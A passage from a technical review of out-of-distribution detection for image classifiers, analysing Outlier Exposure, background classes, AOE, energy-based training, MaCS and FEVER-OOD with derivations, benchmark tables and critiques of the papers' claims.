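The labelled examples at x contribute a cross-entropy whose target is the true distribution of their labels, P(k|x, known). The background examples contribute one whose target is 1/C for every class. Dividing by the total weight at x gives an average loss of:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left[q(x)\,P(k|x,\text{known}) + \frac{1-q(x)}{C}\right]\log p_k$$

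This is again a cross-entropy, with the bracket as its target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the ideal output is:

$$p_k = q(x)\,P(k|x,\text{known}) + \frac{1-q(x)}{C}$$

The handwritten circle that is equally likely to be a zero or a letter O has q = 0.5, and the formula gives the digit zero a probability of 0.55, as before. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the general result with Lagrange multipliers. It holds for a network that can represent any function and has unlimited data, and it does not cover inputs found in neither set.

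If m is the largest of the class probabilities P(k|x, known), the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is:

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{C} + q\left(m - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

A single number therefore has to express both whether the input is known and how clear its class is. With three classes, this can rank a doubtful input above one that certainly belongs to a known class:

| Input | q | Class probabilities if known | Ideal output | MSP |
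|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly background, but class clear | 0.6 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.67, 0.19, 0.13) | 0.67 |
| Certainly known, but class ambiguous | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |

A cut-off of 0.6 would accept an input that has a 40% chance of being background and reject one that has no chance of being background. This is a problem for a user who wants to filter out unknown inputs. The MSP ranking does suit a user who cares only about correct labels, because the chance that an input is known and gets the right label is q × m, which is 0.54 for the doubtful input and 0.50 for the ambiguous one.

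The lowest output probability contains some of the missing information. If at least one class is impossible for the input, that class has probability (1 − q)/C, from which q can be calculated. In the example, q ≈ 1 − 3 × 0.133 ≈ 0.6. This may help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues got better results when they used the uniform-target loss as the score, since that loss depends heavily on the smallest probabilities, which MSP ignores. Using the loss as the score cut false alarms from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

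No score can recover q when every known class is equally likely. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so the right output for the common side is uniform. If the background examples are poker chips, their target is also uniform, so the network would give the same output for a poker chip and the common side of a coin, even though the two are easy to tell apart.

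### Comparison with a background class

A binary classifier that learns to tell known-class inputs from background examples estimates q directly. A network with a background class estimates q and the class probabilities together. Its ideal output is q × P(k|x, known) for each known class and 1 − q for the background class. The coins and the poker chips then get different outputs, because the background probability is close to 0 for the coins and close to 1 for the poker chips.

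Dividing the background probability equally among the C known classes turns this output into the ideal output of Outlier Exposure. As the coin example shows, this step can't be reversed in general, so a background class in principle retains more information. The developer can then choose between two natural scores: q, which is 1 minus the background probability, and q × m, the largest probability among the known classes.

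MSP under Outlier Exposure and q × m differ most when there are few classes. Suppose one input is certainly known (q = 1) and has a top class probability of m = 0.4, while another has q = 0.4 and m = 0.9. The first scores 0.40 on both measures, and the second has a q × m of 0.36. With three classes, the second input's MSP is 0.56, so MSP ranks it above the first. With 100 classes, its MSP is 0.37, so both measures rank it below the first.

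Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these methods with the same architecture and training schedule, so that differences in training could not decide the result. They used OpenImages as background. Besides a background class, they tried a network with C ordinary class outputs and a separate yes-or-no output for "known", all of which shared the earlier layers. The unknown inputs included house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, images from the other CIFAR dataset and, for CIFAR-10 only, faces. The average FPR95 over these datasets was:

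| Method | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | MSP | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | MSP | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| Background class | q | 19.2% | 31.1% |
| Background class | q × m | 16.0% | 35.5% |
| Separate "known" output | q | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Separate "known" output | q × m | 16.3% | 33.1% |

All rows except the first show averages over five training runs. No method was best on both datasets, and the gap between Outlier Exposure and a background class scored by q × m was smaller than the variation between runs. These results do not fit well with the earlier evidence for uniform targets, which clearly beat a background class in the digit experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported that networks with a reject class were not as competitive. A large and varied background set may reduce the advantage of uniform targets, since the network no longer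 has to rely on the features of one narrow group of examples.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss, and its effect depended on the unknown inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, a network with a background class accepted 3.9% of house numbers when the score was q and 8.5% when it was q × m. On CIFAR-100 images the order reversed, and the network accepted 73.0% with q and 55.4% with q × m. The plain classifier accepted 60.4%, so q did worse there than no background training. The two CIFAR datasets came from the same collection, and a network that learns to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages probably relies partly on traits that both CIFAR datasets share. Including the class probabilities in the score reduces the resulting errors, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend q × m as the safest score when nothing is known about the unknown inputs.

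Their experiments also suggest that uniform targets account for only part of the gain. When they trained the class outputs alongside the separate "known" output, the classifier's own MSP gave an average FPR95 of 33.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for the plain classifier. The class outputs were never trained toward uniform targets, so the improvement must have come through the shared layers. Training on background photographs seems to improve the network's features, which would also explain the higher accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they trained from scratch.

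A separate "known" output helps when labels are scarce. Outlier Exposure needs a class label for every known-class image, but the separate output can also be trained on images known only to belong to one of the classes. In a test with labels for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, Outlier Exposure used only the labelled images and had an average FPR95 of 86.4%. The network with a separate output also trained on the unlabelled images, and its average FPR95 was 28.4%.

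### What makes a good background set

The variety of the auxiliary dataset seems to matter more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked almost as well as the whole collection. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as background and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher for better detection. The area was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30, and further classes added very little. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as background hardly improved on the plain classifier.

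The background images must also not differ from the known images in some trivial way that the network can detect. Adding noise to training images produced useless background examples, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and rejected nothing else. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw the same failure when they shrank the known and background images with different resizing methods. The binary classifier reached 100% training accuracy, presumably by detecting the resizing, but did not generalise to other datasets. A background loss that falls to its minimum almost at once therefore suggests a problem.

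A background set that is too far from the known classes fails in a similar way. With house numbers as the background set, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 0.03% of new house numbers but 60.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 62.9% for a plain network. A few visual traits are enough to recognise a house number, and CIFAR-100 photographs lack them.

Background examples that are closer to the known data force the network to learn finer distinctions, but they do not improve detection of every kind of unknown input. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the background images that were hardest for the network, it got better at rejecting the most difficult unknown inputs and slightly worse at rejecting noise. In their text experiments, cleaning the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the known texts more closely improved detection significantly, probably because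 it removed easy cues.

The best weight also depends on the task. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied the weight λ from 0.1 to 2 with OpenImages as background. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 stayed between 14% and 17%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 52.4% at λ = 0.1 to 35.0% at λ = 1 and 33.3% at λ = 2. Most of this improvement came from the test sets of house numbers and noise, while FPR95 for CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. A larger weight therefore did not make up for the lack of background examples near the known classes.

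### Errors on the known classes

A low MSP can also be a sign that the classifier has misclassified an image from a known class. Outlier Exposure can make these errors harder to detect, because MSP then depends on both q and how clear the class is.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives two photographs. The first is clearly a frog if it belongs to a known class, but it resembles many background images, so q is 0.5. The second certainly belongs to a known class, but it is blurred and has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. An ideal plain classifier would give "frog" a probability of 1 for the first photograph and "cat" a probability of 0.6 for the second. Under Outlier Exposure, the ideal probabilities are 0.55 and 0.6. If both photographs come from the known classes, a user who checks the least confident predictions first would check the frog prediction, which is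 correct, before the cat prediction, which has a 40% chance of being wrong.

This requires known images with middling values of q. Such images should be rare if the background is easy to separate, as OpenImages was from CIFAR-10, and more common if it contains close relatives of the known classes. The background examples that most sharpen the boundary can therefore also be the ones that most disrupt the ranking of known images. With a background class, a developer can avoid the problem by dividing the known-class probabilities by their sum. This cancels q and restores the frog's probability to 1, and the background output can still be used to reject unknown inputs.

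The published calibration results do not establish how large the effect is in practice. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Outlier Exposure cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10. But half of their test images were unknown inputs, which all counted as errors. Lower confidence on those images could account for the whole improvement, even if confidence on known images became less informative.

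### Where the method stands in 2026

A more recent comparison uses OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark with fixed datasets and procedures that separates unknown inputs into near ones, which resemble the known classes, and far ones. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, ran it with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. The background images for the CIFAR datasets came from Tiny ImageNet-597, a separate set of ImageNet classes that has none in common with the CIFAR datasets or the unknown inputs. Those for ImageNet-200 came from the other 800 classes of the standard ImageNet. The comparison includes LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training and needs no background examples:

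| Known classes | Method | Near FPR95 | Near AUROC | Far FPR95 | Far AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain, MSP | 48.17% | 0.880 | 31.72% | 0.907 | 95.06% |
| | LogitNorm | 29.34% | 0.923 | 13.81% | 0.967 | 94.30% |
| | Outlier Exposure | 19.84% | 0.948 | 13.13% | 0.960 | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain, MSP | 54.80% | 0.803 | 58.70% | 0.778 | 77.25% |
| | LogitNorm | 62.89% | 0.785 | 53.61% | 0.815 | 76.34% |
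| | Outlier Exposure | 30.73% | 0.883 | 54.82% | 0.814 | 76.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | Plain, MSP | 54.82% | 0.833 | 35.43% | 0.901 | 86.37% |
| | LogitNorm | 57.80% | 0.822 | 25.31% | 0.933 | 86.18% |
| | Outlier Exposure | 52.55% | 0.845 | 35.18% | 0.882 | 85.78% |

Outlier Exposure has a large advantage on near inputs in the CIFAR tests, but this may be partly due to the choice of background. The near inputs come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. Both Tiny ImageNet and the background set consist of classes selected from ImageNet. Their classes do not overlap, but images from one collection can share visual traits that a network can learn to reject. Outlier Exposure helped much less with CIFAR-100 images in the OpenImages experiments, where the background had no such link to them.

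Training with background images helps little on ImageNet-200. FPR95 on near inputs falls by only about two percentage points, and AUROC on far inputs drops from 0.901 to 0.882. LogitNorm, which uses no background images, does much better on far inputs. Accuracy is also slightly lower with Outlier Exposure on all three datasets, unlike in the 2018 experiment that trained from scratch.

Several later methods keep the uniform target but alter the background images. MixOE blends known and background images with MixUp, which takes weighted averages of pairs of training examples. If the targets are blended in the same proportions, an image that is 70% dog and 30% background has a target of 0.73 for dog and 0.03 for each of nine other classes, which is what the ideal-output formula gives for q = 0.7. DOE uses the model itself to transform background images into harder ones. DAL searches for the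 worst-case background distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the real one, a measure of how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. Wan and colleagues report these values of FPR95:

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Outlier Exposure | MixOE | DOE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84% | 51.45% | 20.39% | 20.91% |
| | Far | 13.13% | 33.84% | 15.59% | 21.40% |
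| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73% | 55.22% | 37.84% | 35.28% |
| | Far | 54.82% | 63.88% | 45.38% | 47.33% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.55% | 57.95% | 54.14% | 51.85% |
| | Far | 35.18% | 40.12% | 37.60% | 35.76% |

The original Outlier Exposure method does best in four of the six rows. DOE and DAL clearly help only with far inputs on CIFAR-100, and DOE also lowers accuracy on ImageNet-200 to 79.9%. MixOE does worse than Outlier Exposure everywhere, and on near CIFAR-10 inputs it does worse than a plain classifier. Its blended images may train the network to be fairly confident whenever an image partly resembles a known class, as near unknown inputs do.

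A network with a background class (OCL in the comparison) again performs about as well as Outlier Exposure. On ImageNet-200, its FPR95 is 51.64% on near-OOD inputs and its AUROC is 0.898 on far-OOD inputs. Neither method improves on the plain classifier's far-OOD AUROC, so the uniform target cannot be the only cause of the decline.

The ideal-output formula may explain this. The 800 background classes include many close relatives of the 200 known ones, so q may be well below 1 for many known images, which lowers their scores. Far inputs such as textures resemble neither group, and training may not lower their scores as much. Wan and colleagues instead blame the uniform target, because it ignores how much a background image resembles particular known classes, as a school bus resembles a truck.

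## Changing the uniform target or adding an energy term

Wan and colleagues say that uniform targets cause a harm they call over-softening. In their example, the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the outliers are school buses. A uniform target trains the network to give a school bus the same probability of being a truck as of being a cat. In a plot of a network trained this way, the buses lay closer to the cats than to the trucks, but the plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not preserve distances reliably. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own output.

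### A softened copy of the output

The copy comes from dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax:

$$q_T = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Suppose a school bus has logits of 4 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog. The possible targets are:

| Temperature | Truck | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the output itself) | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.257 | 0.200 |
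| Infinite (the uniform target) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With the target held fixed, the gradient on each logit is again the probability minus the target. For the truck logit, this gradient is 0.20 at T = 2 and 0.60 with the uniform target, so training lowers that logit about a third as strongly at T = 2.

Wan and colleagues learn T during training, within limits of 1 and 10, and discard it at test time. Their joint scheme updates the network and T together on one loss, where D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence:

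$$L_{\text{known}} + \alpha\left[D(q_T, U) + D(p, q_T)\right]$$

The alternating scheme first adjusts T to bring the softened target closer to uniform, then holds T fixed and trains the network's output p toward that target.

Raising T always makes the softened target more uniform, so the best temperature for the first step of the alternating scheme is simply the upper limit. In the joint scheme, the second term pulls T back toward 1. A short calculation shows where the two terms balance. When the logits are nearly equal, the KL divergence between two softmax outputs is about half the variance of the difference between their logits. If v is the variance of a background example's logits, the bracket is approximately:

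$$\frac{v}{2}\left[\frac{1}{T^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^2\right]$$

This is lowest at T = 2. In the experiments, the temperature settled between 1.5 and 2 from every starting value, then fell slowly toward the end of training. At T = 2 the bracket equals v/4, which is half the KL divergence to a uniform target (v/2). So once the outputs on background examples are nearly uniform, the joint scheme behaves much like Outlier Exposure at half the weight.

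Under either scheme, training on a background example such as the bus still drives its output to uniform if nothing counteracts it, only more slowly. This is because the output matches its softened copy only if z and z/T differ by the same amount for every class, which for any T above 1 requires equal logits. The bus keeps extra probability on truck to the extent that training on labelled trucks counteracts this effect. The drift toward uniform is probably useful, because a target that kept truck at 0.54 would also keep the bus's MSP at 0.54 and make the bus harder to reject.

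### What the theorems establish

The theoretical argument defines the separation margin Δ as the average MSP on known inputs minus the average on OOD inputs. Let μ_i and μ_o be the average gaps between the top two logits on known and OOD inputs, and ν² the variance of that gap on OOD inputs. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound, where R collects the remaining terms:

$$\Delta \leq \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - \frac{1}{1+a} - \frac{a\,\nu^2}{2(1+a)^2} + R, \qquad a = (C-1)e^{-\mu_o}$$

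Wan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which some shrinking of the OOD gap increases the separation but too much reduces it. An upper bound cannot establish that, because a method with a bound of 0.8 could have an actual margin of 0.3 while a method with a bound of 0.7 has a margin of 0.6.

The bound does not contain the trade-off either. With ten classes, lowering μ_o from 2 to 0 reduces the second term from 0.45 to 0.10 and the factor on the variance from 0.12 to 0.05, and both changes raise the bound. Leaving R aside, the bound is highest when the OOD outputs are uniform, since MSP cannot fall below 1/C. If uniform targets do harm, they must do it by lowering the scores of known inputs or by teaching the network something that fails to carry over to unknown inputs, and the theorem models neither effect.

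Theorem 2 shows that one training step with a softened target shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than a step with a uniform target. The theorem is correct, but a step at T = 1 would not shrink the gap at all, so less shrinking is not in itself an improvement. A theorem in the appendix concludes that some finite temperature brings the target closer to the true relation between an outlier and the known classes. But it defines the true relation as the network's own output plus a little noise, which assumes that the network is already right. For nearly equal logits, its formula gives an optimal temperature of 1, at which the network would learn nothing from the target.

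### Gains on the benchmark

The case for AOE therefore depends on the experiments. On the OpenOOD benchmark, with ResNet-18 networks and the same background images as Outlier Exposure, average FPR95 and its standard deviation over repeated runs were:

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Outlier Exposure | AOE, alternating | AOE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84 ± 0.95% | 18.37 ± 0.57% | 17.44 ± 0.05% |
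| | Far | 13.13 ± 0.53% | 11.88 ± 0.15% | 10.62 ± 1.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73 ± 0.11% | 30.56 ± 0.14% | 30.09 ± 0.21% |
| | Far | 54.82 ± 2.79% | 45.71 ± 2.88% | 46.12 ± 2.26% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.55 ± 0.51% | 50.53 ± 0.05% | 50.83 ± 0.14% |
| | Far | 35.18 ± 0.63% | 34.61 ± 0.05% | 33.08 ± 0.53% |

Both schemes improve on Outlier Exposure in every row, usually by one or two percentage points. (The paper's abstract reports slightly larger gains in two settings because it uses the better scheme for each.) Wan and colleagues also added AOE to MixOE, DOE and DAL, which lowered the average FPR95 in all 18 comparisons, although several of those gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit seems real but modest. On ImageNet-200, AOE raises AUROC for far inputs from 0.882 to 0.892, which is still below the plain classifier's 0.901.

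The one large gain was on far inputs with CIFAR-100, and nearly four-fifths of that average improvement comes from a single dataset of house numbers. FPR95 on that dataset fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of almost ten points. The gain was also much smaller with a WideResNet, where FPR95 on far inputs fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%.

This pattern does not fit the school bus argument well. Preserving resemblance should help most with unknown inputs that look like known classes, but house numbers don't look like any CIFAR-100 class. On CIFAR-10 images, which resemble CIFAR-100 classes, the joint scheme reduced FPR95 only from 61.3% to 59.9%. The near average gives equal weight to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods accepted less than 0.3% of the images, probably because the background images also came from ImageNet.

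### Random labels as a control

To test whether the resemblance matters, Wan and colleagues also trained networks with random targets. One version gave each background image a single random class as its label, and another gave it a random distribution over the classes. They also tried fixed temperatures. The FPR95 results included:

| Target for background images | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far |
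|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.84 ± 0.95% | 13.13 ± 0.53% | 54.82 ± 2.79% |
| One random class | 20.54 ± 0.13% | 15.47 ± 0.91% | 51.23 ± 2.16% |
| Random distribution | 19.20 ± 1.09% | 14.04 ± 0.61% | 50.19 ± 4.28% |
| Softened, T fixed at 4.5 | 18.70 ± 0.93% | 11.35 ± 1.24% | 46.30 ± 9.58% |
| Softened, T learned jointly | 17.44 ± 0.05% | 10.62 ± 1.50% | 46.12 ± 2.26% |

It may seem strange that labelling a school bus "frog" works about as well as a uniform target. But if every class is equally likely to be the random label k, the expected loss is:

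$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[-\log p_k\right] = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k = L_U$$

Training on random labels is therefore Outlier Exposure with extra noise in the gradient. One bus pulls the network toward "frog" and the next toward "ship", and over many images the pulls average out to the uniform target. The same holds for random distributions, provided that their average is uniform. (The argument assumes that the network cannot memorise a fixed random label for each image.)

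The random-label results therefore show that AOE's gains do not come from arbitrary noise in the targets, but they cannot separate the effect of resemblance from that of a weaker push toward uniform outputs. A more informative control would keep the uniform target and lower its weight, since the joint scheme nearly halves that weight. Wan and colleagues compared five schedules for α only within AOE, with similar results. Learning the temperature T seems mainly to make training more consistent, because a fixed T of 4.5 gave similar averages but a much larger spread on CIFAR-100.

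The AOE paper also acknowledges a limit of the method, which is that the softened targets are nearly uniform anyway for background images far from all the known classes. In the paper's examples, a school bus kept a relatively high target for "truck", while an apron's target was close to uniform.

### The energy score

All these targets, uniform or softened, constrain only the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the level that softmax discards, through the energy score:

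$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}$$

High logits give a low energy, so a detector rejects inputs whose energy is too high. The score is closely related to MSP:

$$\log \text{MSP} = E(x) + \max_c z_c$$

Known inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than unknown ones. The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of the energy and the top logit, so the two differences partly cancel. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number almost the same MSP, 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

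Liu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that ordinary cross-entropy lowers the energy of training images. This is true of images the network already classifies correctly. A small descent step on the logits changes the energy in proportion to the sum of the squared probabilities minus the probability of the right class. This quantity is never positive when the right class has the highest probability, but it is positive for a confident mistake, so the energy rises.

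They also claim that energy is aligned with the density of the data, so that rare inputs have high energy. Cross-entropy does not guarantee this, because a network could add the same function of the input to all its logits and change its energies arbitrarily without changing its training loss. Whether rare inputs have high energy therefore depends on how networks happen to train.

The evidence on whether energy detects out-of-distribution inputs better than MSP is mixed. Replacing MSP with energy as the score for an already trained WideResNet cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. In the later OpenOOD comparison by Wan and colleagues, the same change raised FPR95 on near-OOD inputs from 48.2% to 61.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 54.8% to 60.2% for ImageNet-200.

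### Two margins

Instead of relying on the natural difference in energy, a developer can train for it. Liu and colleagues add a weighted energy loss to the cross-entropy on labelled images:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[\max(0,\, E - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E)^2\right]$$

Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of its margin and grows with the square of the distance from the margin on the other. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, states that known inputs should have an energy of at most m_in and OOD inputs an energy of at least m_out. With margins of −23 and −5, a known image with energy −20 and an OOD image with energy −8 each incur a penalty of 9.

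m_in must be lower than m_out to create a gap. The 2020 paper prints the candidate values in reverse, with −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. These values would let the two groups overlap, so a developer should presumably swap them. Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies. It kept the difference stable, but the energies drifted, and training was less stable than with two margins.

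On a background example below its margin, the gradient with respect to logit k is:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{energy}}}{\partial z_k} = 2\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)\,p_k$$

Training therefore lowers every logit, and the top one most. This makes a confident output less confident, but the push stops at the margin whether or not the output is uniform. With three classes and m_out = −5, the two losses compare as follows:

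| Logits | Top probability | Uniform-target loss | Energy | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 1.10 | −6.10 | 1.21 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 2.70 | −4.04 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 6.67 | −10.00 | 25.00 |

The uniform-target loss cannot tell the logits (0, 0, 0) from (5, 5, 5), and the energy penalty accepts (4, 0, 0), an output with 96.5% confidence. The uniform-target loss was logsumexp minus the mean logit, so the two quantities are connected exactly:

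$$E = -L_U - \bar{z}$$

Here z̄ is the mean logit. If z̄ stays fixed, lowering the uniform-target loss on a background example also raises the example's energy. A network trained with Outlier Exposure should therefore already have some separation in energy, even though its loss does not fix the mean.

### Zero features satisfy both losses

In a last layer without biases, a zero feature vector minimises the uniform-target loss, at log C, and gives an energy of −log C. With a margin m_out of −5, the energy term doesn't penalise this vector for ten classes, where the energy is −2.30, but does for 1,000 classes, where it is −6.91. If the features are meant to shrink to zero, m_out should therefore be no higher than −log C.

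The margin for known inputs has the opposite effect on feature length. A class's logit cannot exceed the length of F times the length of that class's weight vector. With ten classes and weight vectors of length 1, an energy of −23 requires F to have a length of at least 20.7. The two energy margins therefore act much like the magnitude terms of the Objectosphere loss, though those terms use the length of F itself and the energy term depends only on the parts of F that affect the logits.

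### Energy training compared with Outlier Exposure

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same WideResNets with Outlier Exposure and with the energy loss, each for ten epochs with 80 Million Tiny Images as the background data. Averaged over six out-of-distribution test sets, FPR95 fell from 8.53% with Outlier Exposure to 3.32% with the energy loss on CIFAR-10, and from 58.10% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Classification error stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's in all four cases.

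They scored the Outlier Exposure network by MSP and the other by energy, so some of the gain may come from the score rather than the training. When Wan and colleagues applied the energy score to their own Outlier Exposure networks on CIFAR-100, without any change in training, FPR95 on far inputs fell from 54.8% to 50.6%. With AOE it fell from 46.1% to 41.1%. FPR95 on near inputs hardly changed. The six test sets of 2020 were also mostly far from the known classes, and two of them used images from the same scene collection, cropped in one and resized in the other.

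A later replication did not find a consistent advantage. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reran both methods on WideResNets, with 300,000 images from a cleaned version of Tiny Images as background. They describe FPR95 as counting known images wrongly rejected, so their figures may not be comparable with the others, but the ranking of the methods is still informative:

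| Known classes | Outlier Exposure | Energy loss | MaCS, margin 0.5 | MaCS, best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 5.88% | 5.14% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.12% | 48.93% | 41.52% | 37.54% |
| SVHN | 0.11% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet-32 | 39.72% | 31.30% | 30.66% | 30.66% |

The energy loss did much better than Outlier Exposure on ImageNet-32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. It did clearly worse on CIFAR-100, where Liu and colleagues had found their largest gain.

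### Adding a margin to the uniform target

The last two columns belong to the method that Tamang and colleagues propose, margin-bounded confidence scores (MaCS). It keeps the uniform-target loss and adds a term that compares N known images with N background images in each batch. If s_i is the MSP of a known image and s′_j that of a background image, the added term is:

$$W = \max\left(0,\; m - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\, s_i - s'_j)^2\right)$$

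The term's stated purpose is to correct "score explosions", cases where a background image gets a higher score than a known one. The formula does not do this directly, because the inner maximum and its gradient are both zero for such a pair. The term only pushes apart pairs that are already in the right order, so the uniform-target loss has to correct the misordered pairs.

The margin m also requires a much smaller difference in scores than it appears to. The formula sums over N² pairs but divides by only N, so with N = 128 and m = 0.5 the term becomes zero once every known image scores 0.0625 higher than every background image. If the released code instead averages over all pairs, the required difference is 0.71.

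With the margin fixed at 0.5, MaCS improves on Outlier Exposure for all four sets of known classes in the table, but not with every network. On CIFAR-10, MaCS has a higher error than Outlier Exposure with a ResNet-18 (13.3% against 12.0%) and with a DenseNet (18.4% against 14.9%). Using the best margin for each network reverses both results, but Tamang and colleagues chose those margins from results on the test datasets, so those figures are optimistic.

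Their ablation does not show that the combined loss outperforms each of its parts. They compared it with Outlier Exposure, which uses the uniform target alone, but never trained a network with only the new term. When they removed the margin but kept the sum of squared differences, performance dropped sharply. If they added that sum to the loss without its minus sign, as their description suggests, training would have pulled the two groups of scores together, and we would expect performance to drop.

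MaCS also works on probabilities, so, like Outlier Exposure, it doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. None of these experiments trains a network with both the uniform-target loss and the two energy hinges, although the table of logits above suggests that each would make up for a weakness in the other.

### Feature directions that the last layer ignores

Even combined, the two losses depend on F only through the logits. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that a known and an unknown input can therefore have very different features but the same energy. This happens when the difference between their feature vectors lies in the null space of W, the set of directions that W maps to zero. A layer with 128 features and ten classes has at least 118 independent such directions. Moving a feature vector along them doesn't change the uniform-target loss either.

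Other directions affect the logits only slightly. Suppose a layer has three features and two classes, where the first logit equals the first feature and the second logit equals a tenth of the second feature. Increasing the first feature by 1 raises the first logit by 1, increasing the second feature by 1 raises the second logit by 0.1, and changing the third feature affects neither logit. The smallest effect per unit outside the null space, here 0.1, is the smallest singular value of W.

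Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose a repair for each problem. They reduce the null space by inserting a linear layer that compresses the features, for example from 128 to 96, before the last layer. They also add a penalty proportional to one divided by the least singular value, to make the weakest direction count for more. (An alternative penalty on the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values gave mixed results, and on CIFAR-100 some networks trained with it collapsed to 1% accuracy.)

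The compression does less than it seems to, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and any linear map from 128 features to ten logits ignores at least 118 directions. The inserted layer discards some of those directions before the last layer would. Compression may still help, because some detectors create artificial outliers in the compressed space, where more of the differences affect the energy. A network can also lower the penalty without changing any output by doubling W and halving F, which doubles W's least singular value.

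The experiments added these repairs to three existing detectors that train on energy with artificial outliers. VOS and FFS create the outliers as feature vectors, and Dream-OOD generates images with Stable Diffusion. None of them uses a uniform target. Average FPR95, with the compressed size in brackets, was:

| Known classes | Detector | Original | Compression alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
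| CIFAR-10 | VOS (96) | 33.30% | 29.89% | 29.16% | 25.48% |
| | FFS (96) | 33.96% | 27.96% | 25.24% | 24.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS (114) | 72.44% | 72.56% | 67.71% | 63.51% |
| | FFS (114) | 72.59% | 71.28% | 66.09% | 65.60% |
| | Dream-OOD (100) | 50.96% | 42.77% | 44.33% | 66.15% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD (100) | 39.98% | 35.60% | 65.90% | 35.93% |

This ablation tests each part separately. The combination clearly beats either part alone for VOS, but beats the penalty alone by less than half a point for FFS. With Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, the combination does worse than using neither part, and classification accuracy falls to 32%. On ImageNet-100, where the paper claims a state-of-the-art result for the combination, compression alone has a slightly lower FPR95, although the combination has a higher AUROC (0.931 against 0.926).

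Every result comes from a single random seed, and for the CIFAR datasets the table uses the penalty weight that worked best in each setting. Differences as small as those for FFS could easily be due to chance.

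## Uniform outputs far from the data and under attack

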